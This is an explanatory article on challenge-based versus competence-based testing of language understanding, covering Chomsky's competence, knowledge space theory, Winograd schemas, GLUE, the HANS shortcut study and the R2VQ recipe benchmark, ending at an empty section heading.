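# Competence-based and challenge-based tests of language understanding, and why benchmark scores can mislead

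## The two kinds of test and the idea of competence

Challenge-based evaluation and competence-based evaluation are two ways of testing how well a computer system understands language. In challenge-based evaluation, testers score a system on a set of separate task items and usually report one overall figure, which they use to rank it against other systems. In competence-based evaluation, testers choose a coherent area of knowledge and test whether the system can apply that knowledge throughout the area, including in new situations. *Designing Multimodal Datasets for NLP Challenges* (Pustejovsky, Holderness and colleagues, 2021) drew the distinction for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

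Linguists have used the word "competence" since the 1960s to mean the knowledge of a language that underlies what people say. Teachers and trainers use it to mean the ability to do a job or handle a subject. The two meanings lead to different tests and different interpretations of a bad score.

### Items, scores and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An item may be a question with a reference answer, a pair of sentences with a label for how they relate, or a passage with several questions about it. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items the system gets right. Measuring accuracy requires a rule for what counts as right. Under exact match, the strictest rule, an answer must be identical to the reference answer, so "three weeks" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "21 days".

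A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores. Small gaps between scores can mean very little. If a system gets 90% of 200 items right, the standard error of that figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points, so a rival at 92% may be no better.

Most of the systems now tested are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts a great many numerical settings, called parameters, until the predictions improve. The text used for this is the training data. Benchmark designers often supply training data of their own and keep it separate from the test data, because a system could otherwise do well by memorising answers. *SemEval-2022 Task 9* (Tu, Holderness and colleagues, 2022), for example, split its 1,000 recipes into 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the final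 test. Contestants can use the validation data to compare versions of a system without touching the test data. Contamination occurs when test items or close copies of them end up in a model's training data anyway, and it is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the public web.

Developers commonly get a trained model to do a particular task by fine-tuning or prompting it. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. In prompting, they leave the parameters alone and describe the task in text, perhaps with a few solved examples. The choice affects what a score can show. A fine-tuned model has been trained on hundreds or thousands of items like those in the test, and may have picked up regularities in how the designers wrote them. A prompted model hasn't had this training, so it can lose marks because of auxiliary task demands, which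 are requirements that have little to do with the ability being tested. For example, it may give a correct answer in a layout that the scoring program rejects.

### Reproducing information and applying it

By 2021, many of the top-ranked models on the best-known leaderboards scored above the human baseline, but Pustejovsky's group at Brandeis University objected that it was still unclear whether the tasks reflected abilities that people have. The group cited work that attributed the later gains to overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of one dataset. It criticized this approach to evaluation as "challenge checklisting".

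Pustejovsky and colleagues write that knowledge has little value if its owner cannot retrieve it and use it for some task, so any test has a practical side. But a system can reproduce information without understanding it. A system that applies existing knowledge to a new situation demonstrates "a kind of understanding" of how the knowledge works. They call this ability a competence when it covers a whole conceptual domain, and they call a contest that tests for it a competence-based challenge.

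The definition requires both novelty and coverage. A single surprising question doesn't meet it because it covers too little, and neither does a quiz on every sentence of a manual, because it contains nothing new. The paper sets no measure for either condition and leaves open how far a situation must differ from the training examples to count as new. This matters in practice because contestants who train on 800 recipes and are tested on 100 others face new recipes but familiar types of question.

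An invented town library with four rules can illustrate the contrast. A loan lasts three weeks. A reader may renew a loan once, for three more weeks, unless somebody else has reserved the book. Nobody may have more than six books out. A reader with an overdue book may not borrow another until they return it.

To build a challenge-based test, a tester collects 200 questions that readers have asked the library's help desk, such as "How long is a loan?" and "How many books can I take?", and writes down the answer to each. Nearly all the answers are in the library's leaflet. A system answers 180 of the questions correctly, and its maker reports a score of 90%.

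For a competence-based test, the tester invents readers and their borrowing histories. Ana borrows two novels on 3 March and an atlas on 10 March. On 20 March Ben reserves the atlas, and on 22 March Ana asks to renew everything she has. The tester then asks what Ana has at home on 10 April if she returns each book on the day it is due. The novels were due on 24 March, and the renewal extends them to 14 April. The atlas has to go back on 31 March because Ben has reserved it, so she has only the two novels. The leaflet doesn't state this answer, but it contains all the rules needed to work it out.

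The tester writes templates that produce many histories of this sort and sorts the questions into question families, each of which tests one ability. Pustejovsky and colleagues took the idea of question families from CLEVR, a 2017 dataset of questions about computer-drawn scenes. With four families of 50 questions, two systems might score as follows.

| Question family | System A, right out of 50 | System B, right out of 50 |
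|---|---|---|
| Due dates | 48 | 38 |
| Counting loans | 47 | 38 |
| Blocked readers | 44 | 37 |
| Reservations | 11 | 37 |
| Total out of 200 | 150 | 150 |

Both systems score 75%, so the overall score does not distinguish them. A librarian could use system A right away for everything except reservations, but system B gets about a quarter of every kind of question wrong, so the librarian could not safely use it for any of them.

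The competence-based version also has weaknesses. Suppose the word "reserved" appears in the tester's histories only when the right answer is that the reader cannot renew. A system could then get the whole family right by refusing renewal whenever it meets the word. Such a cue is called a shortcut, because it yields right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure, and templates often create them. To remove this one, the tester has to add histories in which Ben cancels his reservation or has reserved a different book. Conversely, the 200 help-desk questions probably include a few that require some reasoning. The two styles differ in what testers try to sample and what they take the score to represent, and a real benchmark can fall between them.

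### Chomsky's competence and performance

The linguist's sense of "competence" comes from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", and performance is "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Chomsky thought that performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal case, where a speaker knows the language perfectly, lives among people who all speak alike, and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction or slips of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. Chomsky says that both a linguist and a child learning the language have to work out from such speech the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

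A generative grammar is an explicit statement of that system of rules. It assigns a structure to each of an unlimited number of sentences. Speakers are mostly unaware of the rules and may be wrong about them when asked. The grammar does not describe the steps someone goes through when talking or listening, a point Chomsky says he repeats because people keep misunderstanding it.

A centre-embedded sentence, in which one clause sits in the middle of another, shows why he wanted the distinction:

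*The letter that the clerk that the mayor hired typed is missing.*

Most people stumble over this. Yet the same twelve words, in another order, give no trouble:

*The mayor hired the clerk that typed the letter that is missing.*

Both sentences report that the mayor hired the clerk, that the clerk typed the letter and that the letter is missing. In the easy version, each noun gets its verb almost at once. In the hard one, a reader who reaches "mayor" has to remember three nouns that still lack verbs, and the verbs then arrive in reverse order. Chomsky refers to a formal result that even an ideal listening device with limited memory can handle clauses that extend to the right (or the left) without limit, but that clauses nested in the middle will eventually exceed its memory. He suspected that nesting a phrase inside another of the same type, such as one relative clause inside another here,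 is harder still. If that is right, the reason may be that listeners struggle to start a mental procedure while still carrying out the same one.

Chomsky calls the hard sentence grammatical but unacceptable. A sentence is acceptable if people find it natural and understand it immediately, without pencil and paper. Grammaticalness belongs to competence, while acceptability belongs to performance. Chomsky argues that the difficulty can't be explained by a rule of English against double embedding, because nobody could write such a rule. A limit on how often a speaker may reapply one rule would not work, because the same difficulty arises when several different rules apply once each. The difficulty is a property of the whole construction. A reader with a pencil can also work out who hired whom, which would be odd if the grammar gave the sentence no meaning.

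People given a timed quiz on fifty such sentences will score poorly, and their scores will reflect memory more than knowledge of English. Chomsky doubted that anyone would find an operational test, a fixed procedure with a yes-or-no result, that picks out exactly the grammatical sentences. He wanted linguists to check any proposed procedure against native speakers' intuitions in clear cases, and to drop it if the two disagreed. On this view, a test can provide evidence about competence but cannot define it. Critics object that a theorist can always attribute an inconvenient result to performance. Linguists who explain grammar by how people use it tend not to distinguish competence from performance.

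### Hymes and the trainers

Dell Hymes, an American anthropologist and linguist, thought that Chomsky had left out most of what a competent speaker knows. In his 1972 essay "On Communicative Competence", he imagined a child who could produce any grammatical sentence of the language but did so at random, with no sense of when to speak or to whom. People would think something was badly wrong with the child. Hymes proposed four questions about any piece of language: whether the grammar allows it, whether people can manage it with the means they have, whether it suits the occasion, and whether anybody actually does it. The grammar allows the sentence about the letter, but people can't manage it. Hymes used "competence" to mean both knowledge and the ability to use it, which includes much of what Chomsky had assigned to performance. This became the usual sense of the word in language teaching.

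Trainers developed their own idea of competence separately. *What is competence?* (Vitello, Greatorex and Shaw, 2021), a report for Cambridge University's examination and publishing house, traces it to industrial and military training, where instructors wanted short courses closely tied to the tasks of the job. American teacher training adopted the approach, particularly in the 1970s and 1980s, and school curricula followed later. The approach appealed because it focused on what people can do rather than what they merely know. In medicine, *competency-based* also means that trainees finish when they reach the required level rather than after a set number of years. *Competency-Based Postgraduate Medical Education* treats this independence from time as fundamental.

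Vitello and colleagues define competence as the ability to integrate and apply knowledge, skills and attitudes to perform successfully and consistently within a specified domain. They say that consistency means adapting to any relevantly similar situation in the domain, not just repeating a performance in the same situation. They also say that observers infer competence from competent performances. Both points are very close to what Pustejovsky's group wrote in the same year. Vitello and colleagues use "competency" for a narrower element, such as one driving manoeuvre, rather than for being a competent driver.

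Trainers disagree about whether competence is the behaviour itself or something that underlies it. Blömeke, Gustafsson and Shavelson (2015), in *Beyond dichotomies*, describe two camps. The psychologist David McClelland argued in 1973 for replacing aptitude tests with samples of real work. To predict who will teach well, for example, testers would film classrooms and look for what good teachers do differently from poor ones. McClelland equated competence with successful behaviour in real life. Richard Boyatzis, in 1982, defined it as an underlying characteristic of a person that results in effective performance. The two views differ for a practical reason, because employers choosing among candidates don't need to know how the good ones became good, but educators trying to produce good ones do. Blömeke and colleagues propose that both camps think of a continuum from knowledge and motivation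 to performance, with the steps of perceiving a situation, interpreting it and deciding what to do in between. A person might have every component and still fail to combine them on a given occasion.

The usual objection to competency-based education is reductionism, the worry that instructors will divide a profession into small abilities and check them off one at a time. *Key Assumptions Underlying a Competency-Based Approach to Medical Sciences Education* lists it among five broad areas of concern. It is very close to the "checklisting" that Pustejovsky and colleagues criticized in ordinary benchmarks, and it applies to question families too. A system might do well on questions about due dates and on questions about reservations, but make mistakes when a single question involves both.

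### Knowledge space theory

Education also produced a mathematical version of the idea. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, explain that they began the work in the 1980s because they were dissatisfied with numerical marks. A score on the SAT, the American college admission test, is a number from 200 to 800 in steps of ten, which allows 61 results. They thought this far too coarse to be useful and doubted that competence could be measured on a scale at all.

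In their theory, a domain is a set of problem types. "Solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients" is a problem type, and each such equation is an instance of it. A student's knowledge state is the set of problem types the student has mastered. Some types depend on others, so only certain sets can occur. The collection of possible states is the domain's knowledge structure.

One of their examples has four problem types, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Four types have 16 subsets, and in this structure only eight are possible states:

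∅, {*a*}, {*d*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}

Suppose one student has mastered types {*a*, *b*} and another has mastered {*a*, *d*}. An ordinary test gives both of them two out of four. But the first student is ready to learn either *c* or *d*, because adding either one leads to a possible state. The second is ready to learn only *b*, because {*a*, *c*, *d*} is not a possible state. A teacher can therefore tell what to teach next from a student's state but not from the mark.

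Doignon and Falmagne call a structure a learning space if it meets two conditions. First, a student must be able to get from any state to any state that contains it by mastering one problem type at a time. Second, if a student in state *K* can learn *q* next, so can a student in any state that contains *K*, which means that knowing more never gets in the way of learning something new. Beginning algebra, by their account, has as many as 650 problem types and many millions of possible states. An adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the earlier answers, can still find a student's state in 25 to 35 questions. Millions of students have used ALEKS, the teaching software that works this way.

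*Skills, Competencies and Knowledge Structures* (Heller, Ünlü and Albert, 2013) describes the early theory as purely behaviouristic, because it identified a student's knowledge with the problems the student could solve. Researchers later added the skills needed to solve those problems. In the current version, set out in *A competency addition procedure for constructing minimal, yet maximally informative tests* (Anselmi, Heller and colleagues, 2026), a tester has to distinguish three things. The competence state is the set of skills a person has. The knowledge state is the set of items those skills are enough to solve. The response pattern is the set of items the person actually got right, which can differ from the knowledge state because of careless errors and lucky guesses. A statistical model estimates how often each of these happens for each item, and infers the knowledge state from the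 answers and the skills from the knowledge state.

The last step does not always succeed. In an example from Anselmi and colleagues, item 1 needs skill *a*, item 2 needs *b*, item 3 needs *a* and *d*, and item 4 needs *b*, *c* and *d*. One person has skills *a* and *b*, and another has *a*, *b* and *c*. Both master only items 1 and 2, so their results are identical even without slips or guessing. The test cannot detect skill *c* in someone who lacks *d*, because the only item that needs *c* also needs *d*. An item that needed only *a* and *c* would separate the two people. In the theory, a test is fully informative when no two competence states lead to the same knowledge state.

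### The same word, or two words?

Pustejovsky and colleagues mention Chomsky's distinction, note that linguists have long argued about it, and turn to education. The works they cite there deal with nurses, business practitioners and hospital residents, among others. They keep a "common core", a coherent set of abilities that an individual has in a specific domain. Tu and colleagues repeat the phrase a year later and also cite Doignon and Falmagne, but don't adopt the mathematics from that work. Tu and colleagues' question families form a plain list that doesn't show which abilities depend on which others.

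The benchmark designers changed Chomsky's idea of competence a good deal. For Chomsky, competence is knowledge that a theorist infers from behaviour, though behaviour can misrepresent it. The designers give credit only for knowledge that a system can show in what it does. Chomsky's competence covers a whole language but excludes knowledge of the world, while the designers' covers one bounded domain, including whatever facts about objects and actions it requires. The difference is clearest in how they treat failure. If a reader fails on the sentence about the letter, Chomsky concludes that the reader's memory gave out and their knowledge of English is intact. If a system fails on an item in a question family, its score goes down whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

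There is still a reasonable case for using the word "competence" in both senses. Chomsky credited speakers with a system of rules mainly because they can understand indefinitely many sentences they have never heard, and he wrote of language as a means for "reacting appropriately in an indefinite range of new situations". The 2021 definition also requires success in new situations. Chomsky and the test designers both deny that a list of correct responses amounts to knowledge, and the designers present their scores as evidence of a system's "underlying operational knowledge". A linguist working from performance data and a tester working from 200 library questions are both inferring a general ability from a finite sample.

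The argument against the word "competence" is that it may imply more than the test shows. Štefanc (2006) separates Chomsky's sense, a finite capacity with an unlimited number of results, from the sense current in economics and management, an ability to carry out particular operative tasks. The recipe contest and the library test fit the second sense. But someone who reads that a system has shown "linguistic competence" may well take the term in Chomsky's sense and credit the system with inner knowledge, when the testers observed only right answers. Later usage has made this worse. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) infers grammatical and semantic competence directly from benchmark scores, while *XCOMPS* (2025) reserves the word for what researchers find in a model's internal activity. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) reported that the field had no generally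 accepted framework for the subject.

The word "competence" seems defensible if it is borrowed from education, where it has meant reliable success in a domain for half a century, but misleading if it is borrowed from Chomsky. Chomsky's sense would add a way to tell a gap in knowledge from a slip in using it. Anselmi and colleagues do this by estimating careless errors and lucky guesses, but a benchmark that only counts right answers by family can't make the distinction, however well its designers choose the families.

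### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of items that researchers choose because they are hard or because they defeat shortcuts. The histories in which Ben cancels his reservation would make a small one. The term describes how researchers picked the items, whereas "challenge-based" describes how testers score a test and what they conclude from it. A challenge set can therefore be used in either kind of test. A leaderboard can rank systems by one overall figure on a challenge set, which is challenge-based evaluation, but a challenge set that concentrates on a single phenomenon can also serve as one family in a competence-based test. NLP researchers also call a public contest a "challenge", and Pustejovsky and colleagues use the word in that sense when they write of a "competence-based challenge".

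Challenge sets become unreliable when developers train on them. *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) examines reading comprehension, in which a system answers questions about a passage. It warns against "inoculation", which means fine-tuning a model on some of the challenge items before testing it on the rest. Because the items are often very regular, a model that improves after inoculation has more likely learned the pattern of the set than the phenomenon being tested. The paper therefore advises using challenge sets only for testing.

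Researchers who rank systems by a challenge set are usually also relying on an assumption about ordinary text, which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) states formally. Let *C* be a challenge set and *D* another dataset for the same task, let θ and φ be two systems, and let *U*(θ, *C*) be the score of θ on *C*. The challenge set assumption is then

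*U*(θ, *C*) > *U*(φ, *C*) ⟹ *U*(θ, *D*) > *U*(φ, *D*).

The assumption is that whichever system does better on the hard items also does better on the others. This can be false, even though the hard items are supposed to require everything the easy ones do and more. For example, system θ could get 70% of the cancelled-reservation histories right and system φ 60%, while on everyday help-desk questions θ gets 88% and φ gets 91%. Hard items may be hard because they are strange, and a system can be better at strange items without being better at everyday ones, so the assumption has to be tested on real data for each task.

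## Winograd schemas and GLUE

The best-known challenge set in language processing is a collection of short texts, each with an ambiguous pronoun. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern criticized the Turing test for rewarding deception and letting programs get by on jokes and evasive small talk. They wanted questions that English-speaking adults find easy and that non-experts can mark.

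A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.*

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.*

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The tester picks one of the two at random and asks what is too big, or what is too small. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" for either sentence, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Any trick that ignores the last word will also give the same answer for both, so on average it does no better than guessing.

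Levesque and colleagues thought that the last word wouldn't give much away either, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. What settles the matter is knowing that a thing won't fit if it is too big or if its container is too small. Their harder example comes from a 1972 thesis by Terry Winograd, after whom they named the schemas:

*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.*

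If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead. The sentence doesn't explain why a council might refuse a permit, so the reader must supply the reason. Levesque and colleagues said that using background knowledge in this way is what people informally call thinking, and they found it "wildly implausible" that statistics about the two words could replace it. They expected a successful program to need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else, though their rules also allowed statistical methods.

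Good schemas are hard to write. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant doesn't work, since pills can't be pregnant. Nor does one about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since racecars and speed go together in ordinary text. The designers changed the racecar to a delivery truck. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis of New York University, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour. The usual version of the test has only 273 items. Kocijan and colleagues point out that even 100 are plenty to distinguish a person, who gets about 95% right, from a program that guesses. But it is hard to rank good systems with 273 items, because at 90% accuracy the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points.

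### The 2016 contest and GLUE

Researchers held the challenge as a contest only once, in 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun problems of a related kind, which the organisers collected from existing texts instead of writing in pairs. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's web page, nobody won a prize and there was no second round.

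The schemas soon reached a much larger audience as part of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from nine English tasks, most of them from existing datasets. In one, a system decides whether a sentence is grammatical; in others, it decides whether a film review is favourable or whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Developers uploaded their systems' answers to a website, which scored each task and ranked the systems by their average. The designers kept some of the correct answers private. They also included tasks with very little training data, to favour systems that could apply knowledge from one task to another.

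GLUE's average gave each task equal weight, regardless of the size of its test set. The Winograd task had 146 test items and the Quora task had about 391,000, so one Winograd item affected the average roughly 2,700 times as much as one pair of Quora questions. GLUE's designers also changed the Winograd task by replacing the pronoun with each candidate noun in turn and asking whether the new sentence followed from the original. The right answer was "no" for 65% of the test items, so a system could score 65% by always answering no. Wang and colleagues warned that scores on this version did not correspond systematically to scores on the original task.

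GLUE did contain something closer to a competence-based test. Its designers wrote 1,100 diagnostic examples and labelled each with the phenomena it involved, such as double negation or world knowledge. The website reported results for each phenomenon, but these didn't count towards a system's rank. The designers described the set as a tool for analysing errors rather than a benchmark. Most attention went to the average score, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE came to serve as "a general marker of progress" for the field.

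Scores on Winograd schemas rose quickly. In 2018, systems based on BERT, a language model from Google, did no better on GLUE's Winograd task than always giving the more common answer. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the 273 original items. A month later another group scored 89.0% on GLUE's version, and by November a third had reached 90.1% on the original. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported in *SuperGLUE* that the best systems had overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE as a whole, little more than a year after its launch. They introduced a successor with harder tasks, including another version of the Winograd test, and again gave each system a single overall score.

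### How models solved the schemas

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis, predicting that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the schemas without understanding anything. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues, who included two of the challenge's creators, agreed that he had been right. They concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning in general.

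Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, investigated where the marks came from. Their main subject was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They fine-tuned it on Winogrande, a collection of Winograd-like questions by paid online workers, with 40,938 questions for training. On the original schemas it got 89.7% of the sentences right. They then gave a point only when the model got both sentences of a pair right, and the score fell to 79.4%. (Guessing would get 25% under this rule.)

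Some of that fall is due to the stricter rule, but the two figures also show how the model failed. It got 10.3% of the sentences wrong and 20.6% of the pairs, twice the rate, so it never missed both sentences of a pair. Since the two sentences have opposite answers, it must have chosen the same noun both times in every pair it failed. In those pairs, changing the word on which the test depends made no difference to the model's answer, yet the usual scoring gave it half marks.

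Elazar and colleagues also removed the two nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody could tell from these what the pronoun referred to, but the model still chose correctly 60.7% of the time. It scored 64.9% when it saw only the part of the sentence with the pronoun. Some of the schemas must contain shortcuts that the experts who wrote them had missed. Other researchers had already found 37 sentences that could be solved by simple word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees. Yet these cases explain little of the model's success, because it scored 89.5% on the remaining schemas.

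In a further experiment, the models had no fine-tuning on such questions, and all of them performed at chance when they had to get both sentences of a pair right. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models had got most of their apparent common sense from the training questions, and that no training set could be large enough to teach all the facts that common sense requires. But the experiment also changed the task. The models had to fill in a missing word ("the trophy is too ...") instead of choosing a noun, and they might have done badly for that reason. The three models tested, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is about that generation of systems.

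### The word-overlap shortcut

Another of GLUE's tasks used MNLI, a dataset with 393,000 training examples of textual entailment. A system reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." A system can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The second method fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words.

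In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems were predicting entailment whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. They searched MNLI's training data for such pairs and found that the premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and did not in only 261. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a system could handle those by learning a separate rule for negation. The training data therefore did little to discourage the shortcut.

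They built a test set called HANS to find out. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All the words occur in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| The words occur in an unbroken row | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| The words form a complete clause or phrase | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

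For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a system couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being implausible. When an example depended on the grammar of a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction.

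They trained four systems of different designs on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI's own test items ranged from 67.0% to 84.1%, with BERT the best. All four were nearly perfect on the half of HANS where the shortcuts work, but they mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on examples that only swapped the subject and the object, like the doctors and the lawyer above. With only an overall score of near 50%, the weaker systems would have seemed to be guessing, although they were following a rule almost without exception.

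People found HANS fairly hard too. Online workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS, so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the systems with 30,000 extra examples made from the same templates. Most then did very well on HANS, which means that their earlier errors were largely due to the original training data and that they could learn to do better. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI items went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the standard test gave nearly the same score to a BERT that relied on the shortcut and one that had largely stopped using it.

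It is less clear what the retrained BERT had learned. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra training, it handled a few of them but got 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. The extra examples still included many passives that don't entail it, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, labeling passives in general as non-entailment.

### Rankings on hard items and on ordinary text

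A leaderboard whose scores are all too high could still rank systems correctly if the challenge set assumption holds and rankings on hard items carry over to ordinary ones. Ian Porada's doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, takes its formal version of the assumption from an earlier paper. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) tested the assumption on pronouns.

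They collected 11 datasets. Five resembled the Winograd schemas, and six contained pronouns from existing text such as news, conversations and Wikipedia. They turned every item into a choice between two nouns to make the results comparable. They then prompted Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and compared it with two systems built to work out what expressions refer to. One was an older Stanford program that follows hand-written rules. The other was Maverick, a model fine-tuned on OntoNotes, a large collection of news, conversations and web text in which experts had marked the references.

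The assumption held for the Stanford program, which Llama generally beat on both the Winograd-like sets and ordinary text. It failed for Maverick, which was less accurate than Llama on four of the five Winograd-like sets but more accurate on ordinary text. The remaining set was made by altering real forum posts, so it may have had more in common with ordinary text than the others did. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original Winograd schemas, on OntoGUM, which includes web forums and video blogs, and on PreCo, which comes from English exams.

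| System | Winograd schemas | OntoGUM | PreCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Maverick | 71 | 90 | 94 |
| Both combined | 84 | 90 | 95 |

The combined system uses Maverick's answer if Maverick finds more than two mentions of the person or thing in question, and Llama's answer otherwise. It does at least as well as the better of the two on all three datasets, which suggests that their strengths partly differ.

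Porada and Cheung could not fully explain the reversal. They thought Llama might be failing to use grammatical clues, which never help with a Winograd schema but often help with ordinary pronouns. So they added statements to the prompt giving the gender or number of the nouns. Accuracy rose only from 86% to 87% at best. When the added statement revealed the answer, accuracy rose to 99%, so the model could use such statements. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that Winograd schemas suit language models. A model can replace the pronoun with each noun and compare the probabilities of the resulting sentences, and it was trained to predict probable text. Contamination is a less likely explanation, because the pattern also holds for datasets that probably weren't in Llama's training data.

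Some of Maverick's lead may come from its training. It was trained on ordinary text, and OntoGUM's annotators followed the same guidelines as those of OntoNotes, whereas Llama saw only 32 solved examples in its prompt. The assumption still fails, because it is about rankings and not their causes, and anyone who chose a system by its Winograd score would have picked the wrong one for ordinary text. Porada admits in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that the assumption may oversimplify what researchers believe. He recommends using challenge sets and ordinary text together, without treating either as the more demanding test.

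### Inability or unfamiliar text

A low score on any challenge set is hard to interpret because the system may have had no practice with similar text. A system trained on trivia questions may fail on tricky questions about football reports because they are tricky, or because it has never seen a football report. *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* makes this objection to challenge sets in general. The objection is weaker against HANS than against most, because unfamiliar sentences might reduce a system to guessing but wouldn't normally produce scores of 0% on one half of the test and nearly 100% on the other.

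Viktor Schlegel and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021, a reading test that comes with no training set. Developers train their systems on whatever they like, and the scoring allows for the fact that the test passages may be new to them. A program writes short football reports in two versions. The baseline version might contain the sentence "She scored a goal from 25 metres away." In the altered version she "almost scored", which changes the answer to a question about the goals. If *B*⁺ is the set of pairs in which the system gets the baseline version right, and *I*⁺ the set in which it gets the altered version right, its score is

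|*B*⁺ ∩ *I*⁺| / |*B*⁺|.

Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 baseline questions correctly, and gets 6 of those 60 right again after the change. Its score is 6/60, or 10%. The other 40 pairs don't count, since the system may have failed on them only because it was new to football.

A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, scored 11%. After the researchers added 1,000 baseline football examples to its training, it scored 9%, so unfamiliarity with football can't have been the main cause of the low score. When they added altered examples instead, the score rose to around 90%, while accuracy on SQuAD stayed about the same.

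The researchers then moved "almost" so that the goal still counted, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away". A model that had scored 94% after training on both versions got only 0.03% of these items right. It had learned to ignore any sentence containing a word like "almost". Pairing the passages can thus distinguish a failure to understand a word from a failure to cope with a new subject, but a high score doesn't show that a system understands the word. The 2024 paper acknowledges that challenge sets can only reveal gaps.

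### Common measures and rapid progress

These contests still helped the field a great deal. When GLUE appeared, most language systems handled only one task and performed poorly on unfamiliar data. GLUE gave every developer the same nine tasks and the same scoring, and it accepted systems of any design. Within months, researchers could see that models trained on large amounts of general text were improving on many tasks at once. They could not have learned this from separate tests with separate rules.

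The Winograd schemas also helped to settle a disagreement about methods. Levesque and colleagues thought explicit knowledge was most likely to succeed, but wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". In 2016 most contestants used explicit knowledge, and their programs did no better than chance on new examples. Three years later language models scored 90%. Researchers have since adapted the format for other purposes, such as checking whether a system is more likely to link "he" than "she" to a chief executive.

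Porada and Cheung found that language models from several developers generally beat the Stanford program at resolving pronouns, both in the schemas and in ordinary text.

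## Building competence questions about recipes

Pustejovsky's group at Brandeis built R2VQ (Recipe-to-Video Questions) to show what a competence-based test could look like. It contains cooking recipes, questions about them, and pictures from cooking videos for some of the steps. A program generates the questions and sorts them into question families.

Recipes suit this purpose because their writers leave so much out. In the collection's recipe for appelkoek, a Dutch apple cake, the cook peels some apples, cuts them into wedges, mixes a batter, pours it into a greased pan and presses the wedges into it. The cook also combines sugar and cinnamon, and the next instruction is "Sprinkle over apple." It doesn't name what to sprinkle, what tool to use or where the apple is. A person knows that the cook should sprinkle the cinnamon sugar, that hands will do, and that the apple is now in wedges, stuck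 in batter in a cake pan. The apples also become peeled apples, then wedges, then part of a cake, and a reader has to recognise them under each name.

The average recipe also leaves a lot unstated. Tu and colleagues counted about 14 cooking actions in a typical eight-sentence recipe. A training recipe mentions 0.6 tools on average and requires another 2.1 that don't appear in the text. It also mentions an average of 2.8 places where the actions happen, such as bowls, pans and ovens, and requires another 4.8 that it doesn't mention.

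### The planned corpus and the released one

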